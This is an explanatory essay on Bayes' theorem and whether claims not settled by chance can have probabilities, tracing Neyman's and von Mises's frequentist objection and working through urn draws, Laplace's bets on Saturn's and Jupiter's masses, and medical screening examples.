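# Bayes' theorem for claims that are not random events, and the frequentist objection

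## Events, hypotheses and the two meanings of probability

Bayes' theorem is a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when evidence arrives. It calculates the new probability from the earlier one and from how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. A hypothesis here means any statement that is true or false, whether or not anyone knows which. The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject reached the Royal Society in 1763, after his death.

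Nobody disputes the algebra of Bayes' theorem, but people have disagreed for nearly two centuries about which kinds of statement can have a probability. Frequentists use the word only for proportions in repeated trials, and they judge statistical methods by how often those methods err. On their view, a claim about the cause of one fire has no probability between 0 and 1 that the theorem could revise. Bayesians do assign probabilities to such claims, as a measure of how strongly to believe them.

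### Die rolls and fixed claims

When we say that a fair die has probability 1/6 of coming up six, we can explain this as meaning that about one in six rolls comes up six over thousands of rolls. Rolling a die is a chance process, a repeatable procedure whose results occur in stable proportions over many repetitions.

Everyone may be unsure of a statement even though it does not report the result of a repeatable chance process. Examples are that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, that a cigarette started the fire that destroyed a particular house, and that Saturn's mass lies within one per cent of some stated figure. The drug either works or does not, once someone has specified for whom and by how much. Doctors can learn more from a larger trial, but the trial does not change the drug. The house burned once, and Saturn has one definite mass. In this report, a "fixed claim" is a hypothesis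 whose truth was not determined by a repeatable chance process.

Chance can still enter through the evidence. In a drug trial, a random draw decides which patients receive the drug, and another draw would have produced somewhat different blood-pressure readings without changing whether the drug works.

People gave odds on fixed claims long before the practice was called Bayesian. The blog post *laplace bayesianista and mass of saturn* (2013) quotes a passage in which the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a bet of 11,000 to 1 that the error in his figure for Saturn's mass was less than a hundredth of its value. Those odds correspond to a probability of about 0.9999. Nobody can rerun the solar system to count how often Saturn has roughly the mass Laplace calculated, so this probability must mean something other than a frequency, if it means anything.

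### The rules

Mathematicians can state the rules of probability without settling what probability is. The usual version comes from the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published it in 1933. In its elementary form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out, there are three rules:

- No probability is below 0.
- Whatever is certain has probability 1.
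- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). When A and B can both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the overlap twice. For a fair die, the probability of rolling a number that is odd or less than 4 is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, because 1 and 3 belong to both groups.

One definition completes the kit. The conditional probability of A given B, which mathematicians write P(A|B), is

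P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided that P(B) is above 0. Say that a friend rolls a fair die out of sight and reveals only that the number is odd. Three faces remain possible, 1, 3 and 5, and one of them is a 1, so P(1|odd) = 1/3. The formula agrees: 1/6 divided by 3/6 is 1/3. The order matters a good deal, since P(odd|1), the probability that the number is odd given that it is a 1, equals 1. Bayes' theorem, which follows from this definition in a couple of lines, converts a conditional probability in one direction into the conditional probability in the other.

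The rules of probability govern how probabilities relate to one another and little else. A loaded die with P(six) = 1/2 satisfies them as well as a fair die does. The rules also don't specify what the numbers measure.

### Two readings of "probability 0.7"

One answer is that a probability is a proportion. Saying that a bent coin has probability 0.7 of landing heads means that about 70% of a long series of tosses come up heads. The difficulty is deciding which series to use. If only actual tosses count, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, however it is bent, and a fair coin that happens to land heads nine times in ten has a probability of 0.9. For such reasons, frequentists like Richard von Mises identified probability with the proportion that an endless series would approach. This removes the effect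 of chance in short series, but it refers to tosses that nobody will ever make. It also ties the number to the series, so no single member has a probability of its own. Von Mises accepted this consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all" when applied to one person.

The other answer is that a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person believes a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayesians usually explain this number through prices. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.7 regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The claim can be about the next toss of the coin, the house fire or Saturn. But the number depends on the person and their information, so two people can hold different numbers without either having miscalculated. Some Bayesians instead want a number for how strongly the available evidence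 supports a claim, regardless of who assesses it. They still assign it to fixed claims, which frequentists refuse to do.

Richard Price, who found *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* among his friend Bayes's papers, explained in a covering letter that people used the word "probability" in different senses, and differently for past and future facts, and that Bayes had chosen his definition to cut off the argument. The essay defines the probability of an event through the value of an expectation that depends on it. If the right to receive £100 should the event happen is worth £70, the probability is 0.7. The event need not lie in the future, and Bayes later equates the probability that an event has already happened with "the probability I have to guess right if I guess it has happened". That is close to the modern degree of belief, although Bayes did not say whose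 valuation counts, only what the value "ought" to be.

Proportions obey the rules of probability automatically. In a series of coin tosses, for example, the proportions of heads and tails must add up to 1. Degrees of belief need not obey the rules, since a person can be 70% sure of rain and 70% sure of no rain. The case that they should rests largely on the argument that a person who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If that argument holds, the same mathematics covers both meanings of probability. James concludes in *A Unified Approach to Understanding Statistics*, a 2003 conference paper from the physics laboratory CERN, that Bayes' theorem holds for any kind of probability, so using it does not make a method Bayesian. A frequentist will apply it to the question of which of two urns a ball came from if someone chose the urn by tossing a coin, because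 the toss gives each urn a starting proportion. No such toss decided whether the drug works, so that claim has no starting proportion.

The two meanings of probability do not share quite all of their mathematics. Kolmogorov extended his addition rule to infinitely many exclusive possibilities, and proportions in endless series can violate the extended rule. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, goes further, holding that each approach has its own subject matter, which should determine its calculus. *What is probability?*, a post on the Columbia University statistics blog, instead treats bets and long-run frequencies as examples of one mathematical concept, much as physical objects can exemplify the points and lines of geometry. For a finite list of hypotheses and possible observations, which is all that most of the dispute involves, the arithmetic is the same and the disagreement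 is over what the numbers may describe.

### Random variables and unknown constants

Statisticians make the same distinction with the terms "random variable" and "unknown constant". A random variable can take a different value each time someone repeats an experiment, while an unknown constant has a single value. Saturn's mass is an unknown constant, but an astronomer's measurement of it is a random variable, because the next night's measurement will differ a little. As James explains, frequentists hold that only what varies on repetition can have a probability, so they assign probabilities to data but not to hypotheses. Bayesians assign probabilities to anything whose value is unknown, including constants.

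In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will land heads. They say a half. He flips it, peeks, covers it and asks again, this time for "your" probability. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat the answer. The outcome is now settled, and the only uncertainty left is the audience's ignorance of it. Their hesitation and repeated answer suggest that people notice the change but will use the same number for both situations.

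Textbooks can blur the difference between randomness and uncertainty. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) write in *The Bayesian Way* that Bayesians treat parameters as random variables. A parameter is a number in a statistical model, such as a coin's bias, that the data help to estimate. The description is mathematically correct, since a Bayesian spreads probability over a parameter's possible values just as one would over the results of a die roll. But James reasonably objects that the word "random" is misleading here. A physicist who gives a probability of 0.9 to one range of values for a particle's mass is describing their own uncertainty, and does not think that the mass fluctuates.

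Three more names recur throughout the subject. Let H be the hypothesis that a cigarette started the house fire, and let E be the evidence that investigators found a cigarette end in the remains of the sofa. The theorem reads

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of finding the cigarette end if a cigarette did start the fire. P(H|E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the find. P(E) is the probability of the find whatever caused the fire. A likelihood alone does not determine how probable the hypothesis is. If an electrical fault in a smoker's house would leave a cigarette end in the sofa just as often, the two hypotheses might each have a likelihood of 0.9. These add up to 1.8, whereas the probabilities of competing hypotheses cannot add up to more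 than 1. For this reason Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who gave likelihood its name, insisted that it was not a probability.

Frequentists and Bayesians both work with P(E|H). A frequentist can also accept that cigarettes start a certain share of all house fires, because that is a fact about a class of fires. The two disagree about whether the claim that a cigarette started this particular fire can have a prior and a posterior probability.

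### From Bayes to the present

*The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) records that Price presented the essay to the Royal Society on 23 December 1763 and that it was printed in 1764, in the Society's volume for 1763. Bayes addressed a narrow problem, which was to find the chance that an event's probability in a single trial lies between two stated limits, given how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. Mathematicians already knew how to reason from a known probability to the likely results, and Bayes reasoned from the results to the probability. According to Fienberg's *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (2006), Bayes never wrote down the general theorem that now bears his name. Laplace, who published his own fuller treatment in 1774 without knowing of Bayes's paper, later did. Later writers called the method "inverse probability" because it goes from effects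 back to causes.

Between 1837 and 1843 at least six authors, among them Siméon-Denis Poisson, Antoine Augustin Cournot and John Stuart Mill, distinguished the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about them, apparently without consulting one another. George Boole and John Venn later attacked inverse probability directly, partly because it treated all possibilities as equally probable when nothing was known about them. Practice hardly changed, and Fienberg's explanation is that the critics had no systematic alternative to inverse probability.

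Fisher developed much of the alternative to inverse probability. He learned inverse probability as a student at Cambridge, gradually abandoned it between 1912 and 1922, and in 1925 published *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, which taught scientists to use tests of significance. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who thought Fisher's tests needed more mathematical detail, developed hypothesis testing and confidence intervals. Fisher quarrelled with them bitterly, but some blend of their methods soon displaced inverse probability.

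Belief-based probability kept a few defenders. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed accounts of it in the 1920s and 1930s, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys defended inverse probability against Fisher in print. During the Second World War, Alan Turing used a Bayesian method for codebreaking at Bletchley Park. When his assistant I. J. Good asked whether it wasn't Bayes' theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so." A wider revival began with Leonard Savage's 1954 book, which derived personal probabilities from rules for consistent choice. The dispute began before its two sides had their current names. The earliest printed use of "Bayesian" that Fienberg found is a dismissive one by Fisher in 1950, and "frequentist" became common only afterwards, as the Bayesians' word for their opponents.

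Bayesian methods were held back for decades because the calculations for realistic problems were too hard. Sosa and colleagues credit their growth in the late twentieth century largely to computer algorithms that approximate a posterior by random sampling. Scientists now use both Bayesian and frequentist methods. The British RECOVERY trials of treatments for COVID-19 found that the steroid dexamethasone cut the daily risk of death by 29% among patients on ventilators. Spiegelhalter's Scientific American essay gives the result in frequentist terms, with a p-value of 0.0001, meaning that if the drug made no difference, a result at least that extreme would turn up about once in 10,000 trials. In January 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, on when companies may base a trial's main conclusion on a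 Bayesian analysis.

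## How Bayes' theorem is derived and used

The derivation starts from the definition of conditional probability, written here for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Exchanging the letters gives P(E|H) = P(H and E) / P(H). Multiplying each equation by its denominator produces two expressions for the probability that H and E are both true:

P(H and E) = P(H|E) × P(E)

P(H and E) = P(E|H) × P(H)

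The two right-hand sides are therefore equal, and dividing them by P(E) leaves the theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bayes took a longer route, proving two separate rules by reasoning about the value of a prize that depends on two events. The first rule gives the probability of the later event, supposing that the earlier one happens. The second gives the probability that someone is right to guess that the earlier event happened after discovering that the later one did. Both rules divide the probability of both events by the probability of the given event. The modern definition of conditional probability ignores the order of events, so it covers both rules.

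### Rival hypotheses and the odds form

People seldom know P(E) directly. They can calculate it by listing rival hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true, and adding up the ways in which the evidence could arise. With only H and its denial on the list,

P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H).

A longer list of hypotheses adds one such product for each. Laplace put this version of the theorem into words in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, and illustrated it with an urn that holds two balls, each of them white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. This result was certain if both balls are white, and had probability 1/4 if one is white and the other black. Laplace treated the two compositions as equally probable beforehand, so the probability that both balls are white is 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5. If someone had chosen the colour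 of each ball by tossing a coin, the prior probability of the mixed urn would have been twice that of the all-white one, and the answer would fall to 2/3.

It is often easier to compare two hypotheses directly. Writing the theorem once for H and once for a rival K, and dividing one equation by the other, cancels P(E):

P(H|E) / P(K|E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|K)].

The ratio on the left is the posterior odds, which equal the prior odds (the first ratio on the right) times the Bayes factor (the last ratio). The Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. When H and K are the only possibilities, odds of 3 to 1 on H correspond to a probability of 3/4.

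The odds form also shows that evidence can be very improbable under a hypothesis without counting against it. Laplace imagined finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". Letters that fell at random would be as likely to form that word as any other particular string of the same length. But a person arranging them would be far more likely to choose a word than a random-looking string, so the Bayes factor strongly favours a person over chance.

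### Twelve draws from an urn

Suppose an urn is one of two types. In type A, 70% of the balls are red and 30% are white, and in type B, 30% are red and 70% are white. Someone draws a ball twelve times, putting it back after each draw, and gets red 8 times and white 4 times.

If the urn is type A, each red draw has probability 0.7 and each white draw 0.3, so the probability of the exact sequence is 0.7^8 × 0.3^4, or about 0.000467. If it is type B, the probability is 0.3^8 × 0.7^4, or about 0.0000158. The Bayes factor in favour of A is

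(0.7^8 × 0.3^4) / (0.3^8 × 0.7^4) = (7/3)^4 ≈ 29.6.

If the two types were equally probable beforehand, the prior odds were 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 29.6 to 1 and the posterior probability of A is 29.6 / 30.6, or about 0.967. Someone who hears only the totals, not the order, gets the same answer. There are 495 possible orders of 8 red and 4 white balls, so both likelihoods are 495 times larger and their ratio stays the same.

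Suppose first that somebody tossed a fair coin and fetched a type A urn for heads or a type B urn for tails. The prior of 1/2 is then a proportion, and so is the posterior. If people repeated the toss and the draws 10,000 times, about 5,000 of the urns would be type A, and about 1,156 of those would yield exactly 8 red balls. About 39 of the 5,000 type B urns would do the same. Among the runs with 8 red balls, the share with a type A urn would therefore be about 1,156 in 1,195, or 0.967.

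In the other, somebody left the urn on a table, and nobody knows which type it is or how it got there. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either type may again start from 1/2 and reach 0.967. Frequentists reject this prior because it is a degree of belief. They accept the Bayes factor of 29.6, which depends only on what the two types contain. Someone who thinks type A urns are rare can use the same factor with a different prior. If that prior is 1 in 100 for A, the twelve draws raise the probability to about 0.23.

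### Updating one draw at a time

A person could also revise the odds after every draw. Each red ball multiplies the odds on A by 7/3, and each white ball multiplies them by 3/7, so one red and one white cancel exactly. All that matters is how many more red balls than white there have been:

| Red draws minus white draws | Odds on A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.33 to 1 | 0.7 |
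| 2 | 5.44 to 1 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 29.6 to 1 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 69.2 to 1 | 0.986 |

If all eight red balls come first, the probability of A rises above 0.99 and then falls to 0.967. If the white balls come first, it drops to about 0.03 and then rises to 0.967. The final probability is the same because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. Drawing four red balls and no white ones would also give 0.967, as would drawing 104 red and 100 white.

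The order of the evidence makes no difference, even when one piece affects the probability of the next, as when balls are drawn without being put back. The factor for the second piece must then take the first into account, so it is P(E2|H and E1) rather than P(E2|H). Multiplying this by P(E1|H) gives P(E1 and E2|H), which does not depend on which piece came first. Without this adjustment, two witnesses who report the same red ball would wrongly supply two factors of 7/3. If both are certain to report correctly, they supply only one between them.

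### Bayes' table and the rule of succession

So far the urn could be only one of two types. If its share of red balls could be any number from 0 to 1, the hypotheses form a continuous range. Bayes solved a problem of this form in his essay. Someone throws a ball onto a square table, so level that the ball is equally likely to stop anywhere, and draws a line through the point where it stops, parallel to one side. The person then throws a second ball many times and counts how often it stops between the line and that side. The problem is to estimate the line's position from the counts alone.

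Let θ be the distance from the chosen side to the line, as a share of the table's width. Before the second ball is thrown, the probability that θ lies in any interval between 0 and 1 equals the interval's length, so the probability that it lies between 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.3. For a given θ, the probability that the second ball stops on the chosen side p times and on the other side q times is proportional to θ^p × (1 − θ)^q. Because every exact value of θ has probability 0, Bayes drew this expression as a curve and worked with areas. Given these counts, the probability that θ lies between two limits is the area under the curve between them divided by the area under the whole curve, which corresponds to P(E) in the theorem.

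With 8 throws on the chosen side and 4 on the other, the curve is highest at θ = 2/3, and about 87% of its area lies above 1/2. Small numbers of trials leave θ quite uncertain. In his appendix to the essay, Price imagined someone listening to a lottery without knowing its proportion of blanks to prizes. After this person hears 10 blanks and 1 prize, the probability that the true ratio is between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 is only about 0.08. It is still only about 0.25 after 100 blanks and 10 prizes, but exceeds 0.97 after 10,000 blanks and 1,000 prizes.

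For the table, the flat prior describes a physical throw. Bayes then proposed using it for any event when we know nothing in advance about its probability. He argued that the throw makes every count of successes in n trials, from 0 to n, equally probable, and that a wholly ignorant person has no reason to expect one count over another. According to Price, Bayes worried that not everyone would find the assumption reasonable, so he kept it out of the mathematical proof. Statisticians still argue over whether ignorance justifies a flat prior.

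Laplace used the same prior to predict the next trial. If an event has happened in all m trials so far, the posterior curve is θ^m. The probability that it happens again is the average value of θ under this curve, which is

(area under θ^(m+1)) / (area under θ^m) = [1/(m+2)] / [1/(m+1)] = (m+1) / (m+2).

By the rule of succession, an outcome that has occurred s times in n trials has probability (s+1)/(n+2) of occurring on the next trial. For an urn with an unknown share of red balls, 8 red in 12 draws gives a probability of 9/14, or about 0.64, that the next ball is red. Suppose instead that the urn is known to be either type A (70% red) or type B (30% red), and that the probabilities of the two types after the draws are 0.967 and 0.033. The probability that the next ball is red is then 0.967 × 0.7 + 0.033 × 0.3, or about 0.69.

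In his famous sunrise example, Laplace counted 5,000 years of recorded history as 1,826,213 days and put the odds at 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Price had already made a similar calculation for a person newly arrived in the world, and also warned that it assumed total ignorance of nature. The rule uses only the count, so it is a poor guide for anyone with other relevant knowledge.

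### Laplace's bets on the planets

Laplace also gave odds on quantities that were not determined by chance, such as the mass of Saturn. Saturn's gravity disturbs Jupiter's motion, so astronomers can estimate Saturn's mass by observing Jupiter. The astronomer Alexis Bouvard turned decades of such observations into 126 equations, each with its own error. In *Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités à la philosophie naturelle*, an 1816 supplement to his treatise on probability, Laplace reported the values that minimized the sum of the squared errors, which put Saturn's mass at 1/3512.3 of the Sun's.

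The method also gave a bell-shaped curve for the error in that figure, with a width calculated from the errors left over in the equations. The curve's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, was about 0.26% of the mass. An error of 1% would be nearly four standard deviations, and only about one part in 11,328 of the area under the curve lies that far out, which gives the odds of 11,000 to 1. The blog post *laplace bayesianista and mass of saturn* calls the approach Bayesian, although Laplace's formula contains no explicit prior. A prior that treats all masses near the estimate as equally probable gives the same curve for the mass itself. Laplace also restated the bet as a prediction that another century of observations, analysed in the same way, would not change the figure by as much as 1%.

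Laplace would have won his bet. The modern ratio of the Sun's mass to Saturn's is 3497.9, according to the IERS, the international service that sets reference standards for the Earth's rotation. Dividing the values in *Astrodynamic Parameters*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the same number. Laplace's estimate of Saturn's mass was about 0.4% too low, less than two of his standard deviations.

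Laplace's bet on Jupiter did much worse. He offered a million to one that its mass was within a hundredth of his estimate, 1/1070.35 of the Sun's. The modern value is 1/1047.35, so his estimate was about 2.1% too low, an error of more than ten of his standard deviations. Newton's older figure of 1/1067, which Laplace cited as close to his own, was slightly more accurate. For Uranus, Laplace gave odds of about 2,500 to 1 that the mass lay in a wide range and about 216 to 1 that it lay in a narrower one. The modern value falls inside the wide range but outside the narrower one.

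The likelihood is probably the weakest part of the Jupiter bet. Laplace derived his curve by assuming that errors in the equations are unrelated and tend to cancel as observations accumulate. A mistake in the theory of planetary motion would affect many equations in the same direction, and further observations would not remove it. Laplace knew of this danger in general, and advised varying the circumstances of the observations to avoid what he called constant causes of error. His odds of a million to one were conditional on there being no such causes, and he had no comparable calculation for the chance that they existed.

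### Where the calculation breaks

A prior of 0 never changes, because 0 times any likelihood is 0. A prior of 1 never changes either, because all rival hypotheses then have a prior of 0. Someone who starts out certain that the urn is type B will still be certain after a thousand red balls in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that surprising evidence for a hypothesis raises a person's confidence in it a good deal, unless that confidence starts at zero.

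The theorem gives no answer when P(E) = 0. If the urn is assumed to be type A or type B, and somebody draws a green ball, both likelihoods are 0 and the formula requires dividing 0 by 0. An observer would naturally conclude that the urn is of some other type, but this requires a new list of hypotheses, which the theorem does not supply.

A missing hypothesis is harder to notice when the evidence is unlikely, rather than impossible, under every hypothesis on the list. Suppose there is also a type C, with equal numbers of red and white balls. If the three types are equally probable beforehand, 8 red and 4 white balls give A a probability of about 0.64, C about 0.34 and B about 0.02. Someone who had not thought of type C would give A a probability of 0.967. The odds on A against B are 29.6 to 1 in both cases, because they depend only on those two hypotheses.

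More data can make matters worse. Suppose the urn is actually type C, and a person who considers only A and B sees 10,000 draws. The numbers of red and white balls will usually differ by dozens just by chance, and a difference of only six gives odds of 161 to 1. In about 96% of such experiments, the person will end up assigning a probability above 0.99 to either A or B, though both are false. No one could detect the error from the posterior alone, but anyone who looks at the draws will see that about half are red, which neither A nor B would produce.

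Laplace's version of the theorem divides by a sum over "all the causes", so it requires a complete list of them. An entry for "none of these" would complete the list, but it needs both a prior probability and a likelihood, P(E|none of these). This likelihood is an average of the likelihoods under every unlisted hypothesis, weighted by how probable each one is if the listed ones are false. A person who has not thought of these hypotheses does not have the likelihoods or weights needed to calculate it.

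In the urn problem, one could let "none of these" mean that the share of red balls is some other number between 0 and 1, with all values equally probable. By Bayes' result for the table, every count from 0 to 12 red balls then has probability 1/13, or about 0.077. The observed count has probability 0.231 under type A and 0.008 under type B. With priors of 0.45 for each type and 0.10 for "none of these", the posterior probability of A is about 0.90. This works only because it replaces "none of these" with a definite hypothesis, which still leaves out a person who peeks into the urn and picks red balls on purpose, or one who misreports the colours.

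The probability of a scientific theory can be hard to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers observed the Sun bending starlight, as Einstein's general theory of relativity entailed. The likelihood of bending given the theory is therefore 1. Calculating how probable the theory became also requires the probability of bending if the theory is false, which covers every other possible account of gravity, including those nobody has devised. Physicists can calculate a Bayes factor between Einstein's theory and any rival that makes a definite prediction, but to get a probability for the theory itself, they would have to guess how well the unknown rivals would have predicted the result.

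## The objection that a fixed claim has no probability

Frequentists object to the theorem's use on fixed claims before any question arises about which prior to choose or which rival hypotheses to list. They hold that if no chance process settled the claim, it has no probability between 0 and 1 for the theorem to revise. Jerzy Neyman gave the most exact version of this objection in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), the paper that set out confidence intervals, which attach a probability to a method instead of to a hypothesis. Neyman contrasted his theory of probability with that of Harold Jeffreys.

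### Neyman's argument

Neyman defined probability relative to a set of objects, which he called the fundamental probability set. The probability that an object in the set has some property is the share of the set that has it. In the simplest case, given in Neyman's *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics* (1938), the set contains n objects, k of them have the property, and the probability is k/n. When the set is infinite, a measure such as length or area replaces the counts.

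On this definition, nobody can say how probable something is without specifying the set. Suppose someone asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the radius. Choosing the chord by its direction and then its distance from the centre, with all distances equally probable, gives about 0.87. Choosing its two endpoints at random on the circle gives about 0.67. Neyman considered both answers correct because they apply to different ways of drawing a chord.

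The next step is to separate random variables from constants. A random variable takes different values for different objects in the set. If a statistician plans to draw 1,000 Londoners at random, the set contains every sample the statistician might draw, and the average income varies from one sample to another. A constant has the same value for every object. The average income of all Londoners in a given year is a constant because it does not depend on which sample the statistician draws.

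If θ is a constant, the probability that θ lies between a and b is either 1 or 0. If its value is in that range, every object in the set has the property "θ lies between a and b", so the ratio is 1. Otherwise no object has the property, and the ratio is 0. Conditioning on evidence keeps some of the objects and discards the rest, but θ has the same value for all those that remain, so Bayes' theorem leaves a prior of 0 or 1 unchanged whatever the data.

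Neyman's first example was the 1000th decimal of π. He called it "a quantity unknown to me, but it is not a random variable". The set of objects that are the 1000th decimal of π has only one member, so on Neyman's definition the probability that this digit is a 5 is 1 if it is a 5 and 0 if it is not. Nobody knew which at the time, because mathematicians had published only 707 decimals. The digit is a 9, so the probability of a 5 was 0.

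Neyman's second example was the average income of the people who lived permanently in London during 1935. The probability that it lay between £100 and £300 is again 0 or 1, and the only way to learn which is to find out the income, which is possible in principle but laborious. He wrote that any calculation that gives a fraction must either be wrong or rest on some other theory of probability. He added that the probabilities 0 and 1 are of no use either. Someone who knows the income can simply state it, and someone who does not know it cannot say which of the two probabilities is right.

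Neyman thought that Bayes' theorem gave a perfect solution when the quantity being estimated was itself a random variable with a known distribution, but that this was very rare. He argued that the parameters in scientific problems are generally unknown constants, so a prior distribution for them "has no meaning". He also objected that even when a parameter does have a prior distribution, statisticians seldom know it.

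He also explained what goes wrong if a statistician uses a flat prior anyway. An ordinary probability of 0.999 is a forecast that the event will occur in about 999 of every 1,000 repetitions. Suppose a flat prior leads to a probability of 0.999 that θ lies between 1 and 2. If θ is really 3, the claim that it lies between 1 and 2 is false in every repetition that gives the same data. Neyman told his audience at the US Department of Agriculture that such a probability describes the state of our mind and usually has no relation to frequencies.

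Neyman held the same position forty years later. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he imagined a government that wants an average for all the farms in the country on 1 January 1976 and surveys a random sample of them. Chance determines which farms enter the sample but does not affect the average itself. Suppose a method that captures the true value 95% of the time produces the range from 1 to 3. The probability that the true value lies in that range is either 0 or 1, not 0.95. It is 0 if the true value is 5, for example, and 1 if the true value is 2.

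### Venn and von Mises on series

The single-member set is a technical form of an older idea, that probability requires a series of cases. John Venn developed this idea at length in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In Venn's series, individuals vary unpredictably while the proportions among them stay fairly steady. The logician Augustus De Morgan had treated probability as reasoning from premises that people believe with less than full conviction. Venn disagreed, and held that logic, including probability, was about the laws of things, not the laws of our minds. He admitted that real series do not stay steady forever and that those in social life fluctuate most. He thought that only games of chance were stable enough for rigorous inference.

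Richard von Mises, who denied that a single person has a probability of death, applied the same idea to history. In a 1940 address, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he declined to consider the probability that Napoleon was a real person and not a solar myth, because this is an isolated fact, not part of a sequence of uniform observations. Neyman later quoted with approval a similar remark by von Mises, that his theory had nothing to do with the probability that Germany would fight another war with Liberia.

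Von Mises defended restricting probability to repeatable events by comparing probability with energy. People use the word "energy" in many ways that don't fit the definition in physics, but that doesn't oblige physicists to change it. The comparison justifies a narrow definition for studying repeatable events, but it doesn't rule out an exact meaning for the wider use of "probability", and Bayesians claim to have found one.

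Von Mises held that an isolated claim has no probability, while Neyman held that its probability is 0 or 1. The two frequentists also disagreed about whether an unknown parameter is a constant in the sense that Neyman's argument requires. Von Mises rejected the common statement that in estimation only the data vary while θ stays fixed. He thought that even confidence intervals involve the idea of many urns with different values of θ, any of which might supply the data.

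### Cases where frequentists use Bayes' theorem

Frequentists accept Bayes' theorem when a chance process supplies the prior. Von Mises called the aggressive attitude of some statisticians towards it "completely unfounded", but exempted Neyman from this criticism. In von Mises's standard case, someone repeatedly picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it. The posterior for each kind of urn is its frequency among the trials that gave the observed result. The same method gave 0.967 for the urn that someone had fetched after tossing a coin.

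Ronald Fisher, a determined opponent of inverse probability, used an example from genetics in his 1956 book *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*. A black mouse may carry two copies of the gene for black fur, or one for black and one for brown. If both its parents carried one of each, Mendel's laws imply that it has two black copies with probability 1/3, so the prior odds are 1 to 2. The mouse then mates with a brown mouse and has seven young, all black. Seven black young are certain if it has two black copies, and have probability (1/2)^7, or 1/128, if it has only one. The Bayes factor is therefore 128, the posterior odds are 64 to 1, and the probability of two black copies is 64/65, or about 0.985.

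Medical screening works the same way when doctors know the rate of the disease. Suppose 1% of a population has it, and a test detects 90% of those people but also gives a positive result for 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 who are well. Ill people therefore account for 90 of the 585 positive results, or about 15%. The statistician Norman Matloff, who opposes subjective Bayesian methods in public research, calls this use of disease rates "entirely frequentist" in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (2025), his record of an argument on the social network X. If the rate is uncertain, Matloff recommends trying several values. A rate of 2% would raise that share to about 27%. In his view, the analysis stops being frequentist when someone puts a probability distribution on the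 rate itself.

Neyman's own medical example was a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients a year, with some error in each measurement. Every patient has a definite true value, but the clinic can regard the values of successive patients as results of a random variable. If it knew the distribution of those values, it could use Bayes' theorem to improve its estimate for each patient. The clinic sees only the measurements, never the true values, but the statistician Herbert Robbins had found ways around this problem. Neyman called his idea, known as empirical Bayes, brilliant.

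These cases suggest that the zero-or-one argument depends on the set over which the probability is calculated, rather than on the nature of the claim. A patient's blood sugar at nine o'clock on a Tuesday is as fixed as the average income of London in 1935. The mouse's genes were settled before its young were born, and the urn on the table has only one type. The probability that the patient's blood sugar exceeds some limit is 0 or 1 if the set contains only that patient, but it is the proportion of patients above the limit if the set contains everyone treated at the clinic.

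The same choice is available for π. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman pointed out that someone could define a random way of drawing a digit from the decimals. The digit drawn would be a random variable, and the 1000th decimal would be one of its values. The digit 9 occurs 106 times among the first 1,000 decimals, so a decimal drawn at random from them is a 9 with probability 0.106. He made the same point about the average income in London in 1935, which would be one value of a random variable under a model of how incomes fluctuate from year to year.

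| Claim | Probability if the set has one member | Probability in a larger set |
|---|---|---|
| The 1000th decimal of π is a 9 | 1 | 0.106 for a decimal drawn from the first 1,000 |
| The urn is type A, after 8 red and 4 white draws | 0 or 1 | 0.967 among urns fetched by coin toss that gave the same result |
| The patient with a positive test is ill | 0 or 1 | 0.15 among people who test positive |

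Whether a quantity is constant therefore depends on the set it is considered in. Anyone who calls a drug's effect constant has chosen a set in which the drug stays the same and the patients in the trial vary. One could instead put the drug into the set of all drugs that reach trials, some share of which work. This is difficult in practice because the drug belongs to many such sets, and the proportion of drugs that work differs among them.

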